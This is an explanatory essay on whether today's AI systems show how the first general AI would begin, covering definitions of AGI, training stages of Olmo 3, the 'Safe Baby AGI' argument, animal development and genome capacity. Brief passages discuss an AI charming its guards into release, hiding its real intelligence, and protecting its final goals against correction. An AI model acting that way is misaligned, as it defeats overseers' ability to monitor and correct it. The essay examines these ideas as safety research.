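# Whether today's AI systems show what the first general AI would be like when it is switched on

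## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can perform, or learn to perform, most of the intellectual tasks people can. Researchers disagree about how much the first such system could do when switched on. It might be capable from the start, like a chess program that plays well the first time it runs, or it might be like a newborn child, who can do almost nothing at first but will learn to talk, to count and, if taught, to play chess.

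Existing AI systems are the natural evidence to consider first, and most of them work as soon as a user opens them. Whether they are good evidence of what the first general AI would be like depends partly on facts about machines and animals, and partly on what "general" and "switched on" mean. People use both terms in several senses, and the choice of sense can reverse the answer.

### Narrow and general systems

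A narrow system performs one task or a small family of tasks and must be rebuilt or retrained to do other work. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car could not make a legal move if someone held a chessboard in front of its camera. *Physical AI* (2026), which deals with machines that act in the physical world, describes narrow systems as limited to what their builders foresaw. A narrow system may be excellent within that range, but extending it further usually requires new data, retraining or a redesign.

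A general system can perform, or learn to perform, most of the intellectual tasks that people can. People disagree about whether a system must already be able to perform these tasks to count as general, or only be able to learn them.

Some researchers count only the skills a system already has. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It grades systems on ten abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, each worth a tenth of the total. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57%. Its zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information, lowered its total by only ten points. A newborn would score far lower than GPT-5, since the test covers general knowledge, reading and mathematics. Ethan Mollick also judges by present skill in *Fable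 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, 2026). His standard is the level of most human experts on most intellectual work done at a computer, and he found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there.

Other researchers ask how well a system acquires skills. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, taking into account what the learner knew beforehand and how much experience it had. His reason is that developers can give a system almost any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. "No one is born knowing chess," he writes, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill may instead reflect the intelligence of the researchers who wrote it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) adds that such definitions are practical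 because they come with a measure, the speed at which a system adapts to new tasks. The ARC Prize foundation applies a similar measure in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), counting the actions a system takes to get through an unfamiliar environment as well as whether it succeeds.

Ilya Sutskever, of the company Safe Superintelligence, puts even more emphasis on learning. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by learning throughout their lives. Patel then contrasted a mind that can do every job with one that can learn to do every job, and Sutskever agreed that he meant the second.

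Many definitions mix the two ideas. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists learning among the abilities an AGI should have. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues sorted systems into narrow and general in 2023, and included learning new skills among the things a general system does. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that generality comes in degrees, and proposed five levels. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject any sharp break because goals and environments are so many and varied that nobody can rank all systems on one scale without arbitrary choices.

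The choice of definition can settle whether the first general AI already exists. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses five families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the family that measures task performance, and not under those based on skill acquisition or human psychological testing. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement of any system.

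The same confusion surrounds newer models. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years earlier. He told Musser, for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate, because mastering language makes an unlimited range of tasks possible.

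If Agüera y Arcas is right, the first general AI is already in use, and it went through a great deal of training first. But if generality means learning new things as well as a person does, the first general AI may not have been switched on yet.

### Realised and potential intelligence

A newborn and a chess program differ both in what they can do now and in what they could eventually do. *Raising AI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett, 2014) calls the first realised intelligence, the amount of intelligence a system exhibits at a given moment, on whatever measure one chooses. It calls the second potential intelligence, the highest realised intelligence the system could reach in its lifetime.

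A human baby has low realised intelligence and high potential intelligence. It soon dies if left alone, but it may grow into an adult who can run a hospital. How much of that potential it realises depends largely on how others raise it.

Potential intelligence is a maximum over a lifetime, so it can never be lower than the level a system has already reached. A chess program with fixed rules may have high realised intelligence on a chess scale, but its potential is no higher, because it will play no better in ten years than it does today. On a scale that covers most human tasks, both its realised and potential intelligence are low. When people describe such a program as high in realised intelligence and low in potential, they can only mean that it is good at its task and cannot improve.

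This distinction explains how two people can disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent. It does not settle when the machine's lifetime begins.

### Four meanings of "switched on"

"Switched on" can mean the first run of an untrained system, the end of its training, its public release, or its first day on a particular job. For a language model, these moments can be months apart, and what the model has learned changes greatly between some of them.

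Olmo 3 7B is a useful example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has published copies from many stages of its development. It is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation with about seven billion adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the network's output improves, and the weights store what the network learns. In pretraining, the longest stage, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of text.

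1. At its first run, before any training, Olmo 3 knows nothing and produces a jumble of tokens. Anyone can check this, since the saved copies listed in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) include one from step 0.
2. At the end of training, it can write fluent English, recall many facts, produce computer code and follow instructions.
3. At release, in November 2025, it knows exactly what it knew when training ended, and nothing of events since.
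4. On its first day in, say, an insurance office, it has the same general knowledge, and knows nothing of that office's customers or habits beyond what the staff put in front of it.

A very large amount of text separates the first two moments. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining, 150 billion for the middle stages, and 45 billion for the final stage of training across the Olmo 3 family. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the middle stages include 100 billion tokens, many of them from mathematics and code, that Ai2 selected to strengthen basic abilities.

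On the insurance office's first day, the staff can give the model only as much text as fits in its input. The limit is 65,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book, according to Ai2's release announcement on Business Wire. The staff can paste in a manual for the model to use in the task at hand. Doing so doesn't change the model's weights, so the next conversation starts without the manual unless someone supplies it again.

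Competence also develops over the course of training. *How2Everything* (2026) tracks an earlier Ai2 model, OLMo 2 7B, on a test of how-to instructions. The model scored 0.09 about one per cent of the way through pretraining, 10.43 at the end of pretraining, 22.29 after the middle stage of training and 27.36 after the last. Someone who tested it at the end of pretraining would have judged it much less capable than someone who tested it at release.

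The opening comparison between a chess program and a newborn therefore compares different stages of development. The owner of a chess program first uses it when it is finished, while parents meet a child near the start of its learning, though the child has already inherited a good deal from evolution. It might be fairer to compare the newborn with the copy of Olmo 3 saved at step 0, and the chess program with a trained accountant starting at a new firm.

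The choice of starting point also affects potential intelligence. If Olmo 3's lifetime starts at step 0, it began with almost no realised intelligence and a lot of potential. If its lifetime starts at release and nobody trains it again, it begins with little room to improve, like the chess program. Someone who says that a general AI "must start as a baby" and someone who says that it "will arrive fully trained" may be describing the same system on different dates. They disagree in substance only if they expect different things at the same date, such as the day the public first gets access.

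### What a good guide would have to get right

Even with the date fixed, today's systems could be a reasonable guide in one respect and a poor guide in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a reason to consider each respect separately. Machines often have one skill but lack others that go with it in people, so success on one kind of task is weak evidence about the rest. Four respects matter most for the first general AI.

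A chess program is, almost by definition, no guide to the breadth of a general AI's skills. Language models are a better guide, since one model can summarise a contract and then correct a computer program. How much better depends on whether a general AI must already have its skills when it is switched on or may acquire them later.

The amount of training needed is a separate matter, though people easily confuse it with what a system can do. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports on a public dispute that November, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, made with the company's Claude model. Elon Musk took this as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive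 in 20 hours of practice, while AI developers have billions of hours of driving data and still lack a car that can drive itself anywhere. Musk was judging a system by what it can do, while LeCun was considering how much training it needs. One reader objected that the teenager had already had 17 years of training. The objection is fair, because any count of training depends on when the counting starts, for people as much as for machines.

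How much the first general AI would know when it is "switched on" depends most on whether that means the start of training or the release. Today's language models know nothing before training begins but a great deal by the time they are released. They can indicate what a general AI would know at release only if its makers also do most of its training beforehand.

Whether a system is harmful at the start has to be judged separately from how much it knows. A system that knows little may still do damage if someone gives it control of dangerous equipment, and a knowledgeable one may do none if its makers restrict what it can reach. Recent models show that a system can have dangerous skills from the day it is released. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 release announcement, reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The figure is OpenAI's own, and doing well on a test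 is different from carrying out an attack, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a new AI system must begin harmless.

### The insect comparison and the three positions

Some researchers compare today's AI to ants and bees, which do a few things well with little training. People can draw opposite conclusions from that comparison. They might predict that a general AI will come ready-made, as insects and today's AI do. Or they might warn that a general AI would be more like a child than an insect, so we can't learn anything from today's systems about how it would begin.

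The prediction works only if AI systems arrive ready-made because of how people build and sell them, since people could build and sell a general system the same way, while the warning works only if the cause is that today's systems are narrow. Language models are a useful test because they are much broader than a chess program and still reach users already trained.

Three positions follow from these choices. In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) expect the first general AI to be naive and teachable. It would have no experience of its own when switched on, and its makers could choose its education. Others expect it to be competent on arrival, because they think its makers will finish most of that education before releasing it, as the makers of language models do now. Sutskever imagines a system that knows very little but learns fast, like a brilliant 15-year-old who goes out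 to become a programmer or a doctor.

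## The view that a general AI would begin like an infant

The idea of a machine that starts out like a child is almost as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought programmers would take far too long to write an adult's mind, so he suggested that they write a program resembling a child's mind and then educate it. Turing hoped that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, which would make the first program fairly easy to write.

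Turing recommended a method but did not claim that every thinking machine would have to begin this way. Some later researchers do claim this. In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger and colleagues cite Turing and write that any practical AGI will "unavoidably" start in a baby-like state. Turing's reason, the labour of programming, can't support so strong a conclusion alone. Pei Wang, one of the paper's three authors, had already offered another reason, based on his view of what intelligence is.

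### Intelligence as adaptation

In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Muehlhauser and Wang debated whether researchers should slow down work on making AI more capable until they knew how to make it safe. Luke Muehlhauser, who was in favour, was then head of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety. Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, was against.

Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system never knows everything relevant to its task and never has time to work out everything that follows from what it does know. It has to make the best use of what it has and change its beliefs as it learns more. This definition excludes some systems that other researchers would count as intelligent. It rules out AIXI, a mathematical design for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power,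 and ordinary computer programs whose knowledge and goals never change.

Wang concludes that a system that learns will form new goals while pursuing its old ones, and that which goals it forms will depend on what it has come to believe. A person might take up running to lose weight and end up caring more about winning races. Similarly, two copies of the same AI with the same first goals could end up with very different goals after different experiences. Wang therefore thinks that making an AI friendly is mainly a matter of educating it well, especially in its early years. On this view, designers can't guarantee that an AI will be safe, just as parents can't guarantee that their baby will never become a criminal.

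He doesn't think education can guarantee safety either. Teachers would have to control everything the system experienced, which is impossible in practice. Even a system with good goals could do damage in an unfamiliar situation because it didn't know any better.

Wang's definition doesn't imply that a general AI would begin like an infant, so Wang and his co-authors needed a further argument for that. The definition requires a system to keep learning, but doesn't specify how much it knows at the start. A surgeon with 30 years' experience also adapts while working with insufficient knowledge and resources.

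### The argument of *Safe Baby AGI*

Bieger and colleagues were responding to proposals to slow or stop AGI research until theorists could guarantee its safety. They thought that nobody could give such a guarantee for a system that learns in an unpredictable world. They looked for safety instead in the condition in which such a system would have to begin. Their argument has five steps:

1. A general system must cope with environments that its designers did not foresee.
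2. Its designers cannot write in by hand all the knowledge it would need.
3. It therefore starts with little knowledge.
4. Acquiring knowledge and drawing conclusions from it take time, energy and hardware.
5. When its makers switch it on, it is therefore weak, they can observe its development, and they can decide how to bring it up.

Most people would accept that a general system must cope with the unforeseen. To do so it must be able to learn, but it could also know a great deal already. Existing knowledge can help in new situations, as knowing what a bus timetable is helps a traveller in a strange city.

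Bieger and colleagues thought that hand-coding the knowledge of an adult, or even a child, bordered on the impossible, and that it would be undesirable for safety reasons even if enough people were available to do it. Their claim about hand-coding has held up well. Olmo 3, for example, learned its facts from text.

But the same example shows that the next step in the argument doesn't follow. A system whose designers can't write the knowledge in must start with little only if it has no other source of knowledge before it is switched on. Bieger and colleagues considered two sources, the designers and the system's own later experience. They left out learning from recorded data before anyone uses the system, as language models do in pretraining. This source was easier to overlook at the time. A year earlier, their paper *Raising AI* had described the typical machine-learning project as producing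 a system for a single, well-defined task, and such a system didn't look like a step towards a general one.

A defender could reply that pretraining is the system's childhood, and that a general AI does start with little if "switched on" means its first run. In that case, the makers' role is rather different from the one *Safe Baby AGI* describes. Bieger and colleagues wanted to guide an AI through stages of moral development, and to teach it the risks of aggression and the value of relationships. Ai2 had some of a parent's influence over Olmo 3 because it chose the text the model learned from, and it can examine copies saved during training, which parents can't do with a child. But nobody talked to the model during pretraining, corrected its conduct or introduced it to the world gradually.

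The claim that learning takes time and resources is sound. Even a very powerful computer can't draw every conclusion that follows from what it knows, because there are infinitely many. But the claim doesn't establish a minimum time that a system would stay ignorant, or a limit on the harm it could do in the meantime.

The final step requires that the makers can see what the system can do. Bieger and colleagues argue that a baby-level AI could not charm its guards into releasing it or hide its real intelligence. They also think its makers would notice if it were rapidly improving itself, gathering resources or learning about warfare, and could intervene. *The Pedagogical Pentagon* (Bieger, Thórisson and Steunebrink, 2017), a later paper by two of the same authors and a third, makes noticing look harder. It points out that a learner may do badly on a test because it lacks the skill, misunderstood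 the instructions or didn't care about doing well, so a teacher who sees only the score can't tell which of these is the reason.

*Safe Baby AGI* also says that supervision would become much harder once a system could both read and use the internet, because it could then take in vast amounts of knowledge if its hardware and software allowed. Bieger and colleagues advise preventing such sudden gains and letting an AI develop only as far as its makers are comfortable with. Language models take in a great deal of internet text in pretraining. If developers make the first general AI the same way, the period when it is easy to supervise will end in the laboratory, before release.

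### What tutoring did for simple learners

If a general AI started with little, its upbringing would matter a great deal. Bieger and colleagues tried to illustrate this in *Raising AI* with three small computer tasks. In the first, a learner had to find its way across a 15-by-15 grid. In the second, it had to solve a sliding puzzle with three columns and two rows. In the third, it had to complete a puzzle of the same size and a 5-by-5 grid, one after the other.

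The learner used Q-learning, a simple method of trial and error. It kept a table with a number for every possible action in every situation, which was its estimate of the reward that would follow. After each move it adjusted the estimate for that move by this rule:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.05 × (reward + 0.75 × best estimate in the next situation − old estimate)

The 0.05 determines how quickly the estimates change, and the 0.75 makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. Every estimate started at zero, so the learner had no basis for preferring any move until it first reached the goal and received a reward of 100. The estimate for the last move before the goal would then rise from 0 to 5. When the learner next arrived at the square beside the goal, the estimate for the move that took it there would rise by 0.05 × 0.75 × 5, or about 0.19. The effect of the reward could take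 a very large number of moves to spread back through the table.

The size of the table adds to the problem. The larger grid has 225 positions, and the puzzle has 360 arrangements that a player can reach by sliding tiles. The combined task has 9,000 situations, because each of those 360 arrangements can occur with any of 25 positions.

Bieger and colleagues compared an untutored learner with learners that had help of seven kinds.

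| Method | What the tutor did | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic rewards | Took off a point for each bad move, so that the learner had feedback before it reached the goal | Grid, puzzle |
| Decomposition | Let the learner practise the puzzle and the grid separately | Combined task |
| Simplification | Began with easy starting positions and, for the grid, a smaller area | Grid, puzzle |
| Situation selection | Put the learner back into situations that it was getting wrong | Grid, puzzle |
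| Teleoperation | Took control and made the right moves for it | Grid, puzzle |
| Demonstration | Went to the learner's position and then took a step towards the goal | Grid |
| Coaching | Told the learner which move to make, though it still had to learn what the instructions meant | Puzzle |

They counted the training steps each learner needed before it behaved perfectly and plotted the results on a logarithmic scale, which runs from a thousand to a million steps for the grid. In every comparison plotted, the tutored learner needed fewer steps, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

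This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The researchers stressed that theirs was "not an experimental study", and that the results did not show that any method was better in general or that tutoring always helped. They plotted only positive results. They also described ways tutoring could go wrong. A chess pupil who earns too many points for capturing pieces may pass up a winning move to keep capturing. A learner that practises two halves of a task separately may have to relearn part of it if the rewards for the halves don't match those for the whole.

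The demonstrations therefore show that help can save an ignorant learner a lot of time, but not that a general AI would be an ignorant learner. Bieger and colleagues discussed a method that suggests how it might avoid being one, though they did not try it. The method was to fill in the learner's table before practice begins, which they compared with explaining a task to a pupil. They left it out because a learner that started with almost correct numbers would show "nothing interesting", but such a learner would have performed well on its first run. The untutored learner started from nothing because the researchers had set its estimates to zero, and they could instead have copied in the table of a learner that had finished.

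*Raising AI* observes that nobody shuts children in a library and hopes they will work out how to read, yet researchers often expect something similar of machines. Pretraining a language model is fairly close to shutting it in a library, and it has worked much better than the comparison suggests.

### Systems designed to start nearly empty

According to Bieger and colleagues in the 2017 paper, researchers who aim to build AGI often deliberately give their systems very little knowledge of any particular subject, "to preserve their generality", so the systems start in a baby-like state. The reasoning is that a system with a lot of built-in knowledge about chess or driving may be less suited to anything else, so starting with little knowledge would help make a system general.

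*Raising AI* gives three examples of systems whose designers meant them to begin humbly and learn good behaviour by dealing with a complex world. Wang's NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) applies his idea of reasoning with insufficient knowledge and resources. Thórisson and his collaborators developed AERA, and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel leads the OpenCog project. Bieger and colleagues mention a proposal to assess such systems in an imitation preschool, where testers could judge a system's stage of development as well as its intelligence.

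Bas Steunebrink, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, took a similar approach to safety in a project called EXPAI (experience-based AI). The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, describes EXPAI as an alternative to relying only on a mathematical proof that a machine is safe. Researchers would teach the machine and test it in complex, unfamiliar situations. Steunebrink wanted to know how to grow an agent "from baby beginnings" so that it acquired a sound understanding of the world and good values.

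All of this is evidence of what the designers intended. *Raising AI* calls the three systems "aspiring". An empty system that its makers hope will become general isn't yet evidence of how general systems begin, and neither is a trained language model if it falls short of being general. The designers' plans alone also don't show that a general system has to start empty, because that is a question about learning and prior knowledge.

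The designers acknowledged that a system with no knowledge can do little except explore, either at random or in some systematic order. Bieger and colleagues warn that this becomes impractical in a complicated world, however sophisticated the learner is. An ordinary kitchen presents far more situations than the 9,000 in the combined puzzle and grid. Bieger and colleagues conclude that systems that start with no knowledge need teachers, who can direct their attention to what matters or give them the knowledge directly.

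One could draw the opposite conclusion, that the system should be given knowledge before it starts. The 2017 paper considers learning from "an unstructured pile of data", but judges that this greatly limits the range of tasks a system can learn in practice. That view was reasonable at the time, but language models have since learned a very wide range of tasks from collections of text far too large for anyone to organise into lessons.

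Teaching may still help a system that has already learned a great deal. In *AI Pedagogy*, Patania, Annese and colleagues observe that language models learn very well from large, fixed collections of data but have difficulty acquiring complex knowledge as they go along. They had one AI teach another an unfamiliar system of categories. In some lessons the teacher explained from general principles, let the pupil work up from examples, or guided the pupil's inquiry. In others the pupil asked the questions, and some lessons combined these methods. After a fixed number of exchanges, the pupil had to use the categories in a guessing game.

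The pupil in *AI Pedagogy* (2025) is "naïve" in a much narrower sense than the pupil in *Safe Baby AGI*. It doesn't yet know the categories being taught, but it already understands the language used to teach them. A general AI could be an infant in this narrower sense at the start of every new job, while knowing far more than its teachers about most other things.

### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser and Wang disagreed about whether safety research has to wait for infant machines. Wang argued that nobody could work out how to educate an AGI without a good understanding of how it worked. He thought researchers would learn most of what they needed by interacting with "baby AGIs", much as many people learn to bring up children by having them. He concluded that learning how to make AGI safe could not take priority over learning how to build it.

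Muehlhauser replied that he had listed open problems in AI safety, most of which did not require knowing how to build an AGI. He said that nobody can tell a machine to do what humans want, partly because nobody knows what that is. Philosophers could work on this, he said, and so could AI researchers who study how machines might learn people's preferences. Wang ended the exchange without responding to this point.

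Muehlhauser's example is good because what people want does not depend on the design of any machine. Wang's argument is more convincing about teaching itself, because how a lesson will change a system depends on that system's design and would be hard to find out without a system to teach. *The Pedagogical Pentagon* notes, for example, that there is no point in explaining something by analogy to a learner that can't reason by analogy.

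Muehlhauser wasn't sure that he and Wang disagreed about education itself, since the approach to safety that he favoured also had an AI learn human values. They did disagree about whether education could change a system's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake rather than as a means to something else. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Muehlhauser argued that an advanced AI would have a reason to protect its final goals, because it would be more likely to achieve them if it still had them in the future, so experience might change its methods but not those goals. Wang believed that goals acquired through experience could come to matter more than the ones a system began with.

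Neither man had a general AI to test his view on. If Muehlhauser is right, teachers would have to get a system's final goals right before it became capable enough to resist correction. A baby stage would then be more valuable, because it might be their only chance to do so, but it would offer less assurance of safety than *Safe Baby AGI* suggests.

### Whether a new kind of mind would be like a child

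Several commenters on the Muehlhauser and Wang dialogue doubted the comparison with children altogether. One complained that people confuse building a safe AI with the unrelated task of raising a child to be a good citizen. Another replied that the comparison would be exact for a machine that had a simulated body and developed the way an infant's brain does. This commenter added that researchers such as Wang and Goertzel, whose designs are not modelled on the brain, also expect their systems to learn like children.

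The objection is weaker against Wang than against some of his supporters. He wrote that an AGI's behaviour would depend on its body, its initial motivation and its experience, and that none of these had to be human-like. The 2017 paper also warns teachers not to carry over assumptions from human education, because artificial minds could vary far more than human ones do. A machine might know as little as a baby without responding as a baby does to praise, example or affection. This is a bigger problem for someone who expects a good upbringing to make the first general AI safe than for someone who predicts only that it will be ignorant.

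One commenter argued that no education could make humans as self-sacrificing as worker ants, because humans will always keep some instinct for self-preservation. An AGI might also have fixed attitudes, and its makers could wire them in more firmly than evolution has wired any animal's instincts. If so, education couldn't remove them.

Another commenter suggested that Wang might respond that an AI has to be trained before it is intelligent, and that the only way people know how to train intelligence is the way they educate humans. On this argument, an AI without human-like instincts and learning abilities would never become intelligent, because people wouldn't know how to train it. Human teachers could therefore influence any AI that did become intelligent.

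Language models are a strong counterexample. They lack a baby's urge to imitate the people around it or seek comfort from them, yet developers have trained them, using methods quite unlike a school's. The response also conflates ability with motivation. The ant example concerns values, and a student can learn chemistry from a teacher without adopting any of the teacher's values. Wang accepted that a system's initial goals matter but denied that they would always dominate its decisions, so his position allows some attitudes to be as fixed as the commenter feared.

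Other commenters pointed out that people aren't especially good at raising children, who sometimes grow up to be awful adults. A defender of Wang replied that an AI's makers would have advantages that parents lack. They could monitor its thoughts directly, copy the versions that turned out well, and raise it in a virtual world they controlled. A computer program is easy to copy, but monitoring its thoughts isn't straightforward because it may store what it knows in a form its makers can't interpret, as Bieger and colleagues acknowledge.

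### No known AI is intelligent without training

The defenders had a better argument, based on existing AI systems. One commenter on the Muehlhauser and Wang dialogue replied that no known AI works the way some of Wang's critics seemed to imagine, superintelligent from its first moment without any education. Another noted that even the narrow systems of 2012 needed long training to learn their specific functions.

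A chess program can play well on its first run if its programmers have written in its rules of play. Wang would not count it as an exception, because it doesn't adapt and so, in his view, is skilled but not intelligent. The evidence from systems that do learn has become stronger since 2012. Even Olmo 3 could do nothing useful before its training.

This supports the claim that a general AI would have to learn most of what it knows, but it doesn't show when the learning would happen or that each new machine would have to repeat it. Another commenter on the dialogue remarked that people can clone adult machine minds, so for a machine there is no real distinction between learned and innate knowledge. A human baby can't inherit its mother's education, but anyone who has a trained model's weights can start a second copy that knows everything the first one learned in training. Even if the first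 general AI does have something like a childhood, the public may meet a copy that never went through one.

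## Whether narrow systems resemble ants and bees

Some people compare today's AI systems to ants and bees to explain why the systems work as soon as someone starts using them. A new adult bee can clean a honeycomb cell without being taught, and a chess program can play a strong game the first time its owner opens it. On this view, both are ready early, with little training, because they do only a few things, so they don't show how a general system would begin.

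The argument holds only if insects have a small set of fixed skills, narrow AI systems work with little training, and narrowness causes the early start.

### Animals that start able and animals that start helpless

Biologists call a species precocial if its young can largely cope from birth or hatching, and altricial if they start helpless and depend on a long period of care and learning. Sloman and Chappell (2005) applied this distinction to machines in *The Altricial-Precocial Spectrum for Robots*. A newly hatched precocial chick looks for food and pecks at it, and a newborn deer can find a nipple and run with the herd within hours. Human babies, young hunting mammals and the chicks of nest-building birds can do very little, but some grow into adults with far more impressive mental skills.

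Sloman, a computer scientist, and Chappell, a biologist, considered what leads natural selection to favour each pattern. An animal tends to have a skill from the start if it would have no chance to learn it, if a mistake would kill it, or if learning would take too long. Young blackcaps make their first migration alone, so they can't learn the route from an adult. Newly hatched Atlantic salmon already recognise predators, and one that had to learn from experience might be eaten the first time it met one. Wildebeest calves have to keep up with the herd soon after birth, so they have little time to learn to run.

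Learning works better than instinct where conditions vary too much for natural selection to produce one reliable response. This might explain why grazing animals have many skills at birth while hunters tend to start helpless, since fleeing prey is less predictable than grass. But learning also has drawbacks. The human brain uses about 20% of the energy the body burns at rest, and parents who guard and feed helpless young for a long time put themselves at risk and breed less often.

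None of these conditions concerns how many things an animal can do. Animals that function well soon after birth can still have many abilities. A new-born deer sees, balances, runs and finds its mother's milk, and it isn't narrow in the way a chess program is.

However, a narrow task does make it easier to give a machine its skills from the start, and this is the soundest part of the insect comparison. Sloman and Chappell thought a machine that controls an aircraft should be built this way, because its task changes little and a mistake during learning could be disastrous. A robot that cares for elderly people would have to learn much more on the job, because its tasks would vary widely and change over time. Builders can prepare a machine only for what they can foresee, and a fixed task is easier to foresee than life in someone's home.

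Sloman and Chappell also conjectured that each species has its own mixture of skills, some present early and some learned, rather than belonging wholly at one end or the other. The chicks of some cliff-nesting birds are helpless in most ways, but their first flight has to succeed. Honeybees are also mixed. A larva has no legs and relies on adult workers for food, but the adult it becomes starts work in the hive almost at once and usually begins foraging two or three weeks later.

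Even an animal that starts helpless has inborn tendencies that shape what it learns. In experiments, rats readily learned to connect the taste of water with sickness and the sound of a bell with an electric shock, but they could not learn to connect a noise with sickness or a taste with a shock. Sloman and Chappell thought that humans and a few other species inherit something more powerful, a tendency to experiment, store what they find interesting, and combine the stored pieces. For example, an infant that can pick up an object and move its hand to its mouth may combine the two into one action, and later use that action as part of a longer one.

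They described a simple program with a similar ability. At first it gave up on complicated tasks, because it had only basic actions to search through. After practising on suitable smaller problems and storing the solutions, it could suddenly solve a class of fairly difficult counting problems. Its programmers had to supply the ability to store and combine actions before it could learn this way.

### How much an animal inherits

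In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genes rather than from clever ways of learning. Developers trained one neural network to answer questions about pictures using more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for nearly four months to get as many answers. Yet a colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt from the start. No known method of learning is fast enough to explain this, so Zador concludes that these animals must be born with most of the ability.

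One of his examples is deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When mothers of one species raised the young of another, the young still dug burrows like those of their biological parents, so they can't have learned the design from their foster mothers.

Zador also gives an evolutionary reason. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If their adults perform equally well, the first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the first month and its generations are shorter. The second species can do well only if learning makes its adults better, which is likely when the environment changes within a single lifetime. For example, a fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit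 trees are.

Zador states that most of the behaviour of insects and other short-lived animals is innate, which supports the insect half of the comparison. But genes can't specify everything, at least in a large brain. He calculated the shortfall for humans as follows:

- The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, and can hold at most about one gigabyte of information.
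- The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, or nerve cells, each with more than 10³ connections, so it has at least 10¹⁴ connections.
- Specifying which of 10¹¹ neurons a connection leads to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits.
- A complete list would take 37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460,000 gigabytes.

Zador estimates that the genome's capacity is at least a million times too small to specify every connection in the brain. His rounded figures give a ratio closer to half a million, but he counts only a thousand connections per neuron, so the true gap may well be larger.

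The worm *C. elegans* is at the other extreme, with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Its genome has room to specify every connection, and worms of an inbred strain have largely the same wiring. Honeybees fall in between, with about a million neurons (Menzel, 2012, *The honeybee as a model for understanding the basis of cognition*). If each neuron had a thousand connections, as in Zador's estimate for humans, a complete list would take about 2.5 gigabytes, more than the human genome can hold. So even a bee probably can't inherit a full wiring diagram.

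Zador argues that animals inherit a set of rules for growing a brain. The NESS's *AI and Scaffolding Networks* (2019), a blog post about his argument, compares this to the way bees build a nest, with each bee following simple steps and none having a plan of the finished nest. The post also suggests that baby squirrels may be no better at climbing than baby mice, but are much better at learning to climb. The blogger considered Zador's argument a good overview of what neuroscientists already knew, with no new concept in it, which makes it less original but does not weaken it.

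The argument affects what should count as training. A neural network usually begins with almost no knowledge, so its training has to do the work that both evolution and individual learning do in animals. Zador remarks that "supervised evolution" might be as accurate, or inaccurate, a name for developers' main method as "supervised learning." Comparing a network's whole training with only what a bee learns during its life leaves out most of the bee's preparation, which happened over hundreds of millions of years of its ancestors' evolution.

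Evolution and training are only loosely alike. Training adjusts a network's connections directly, while evolution changes a brain only through the genes, and nothing a bee's ancestors learned passed into those genes. Still, the parallel is close enough to show that what a bee learns itself is a small part of what produced its skill.

### What ants and bees learn

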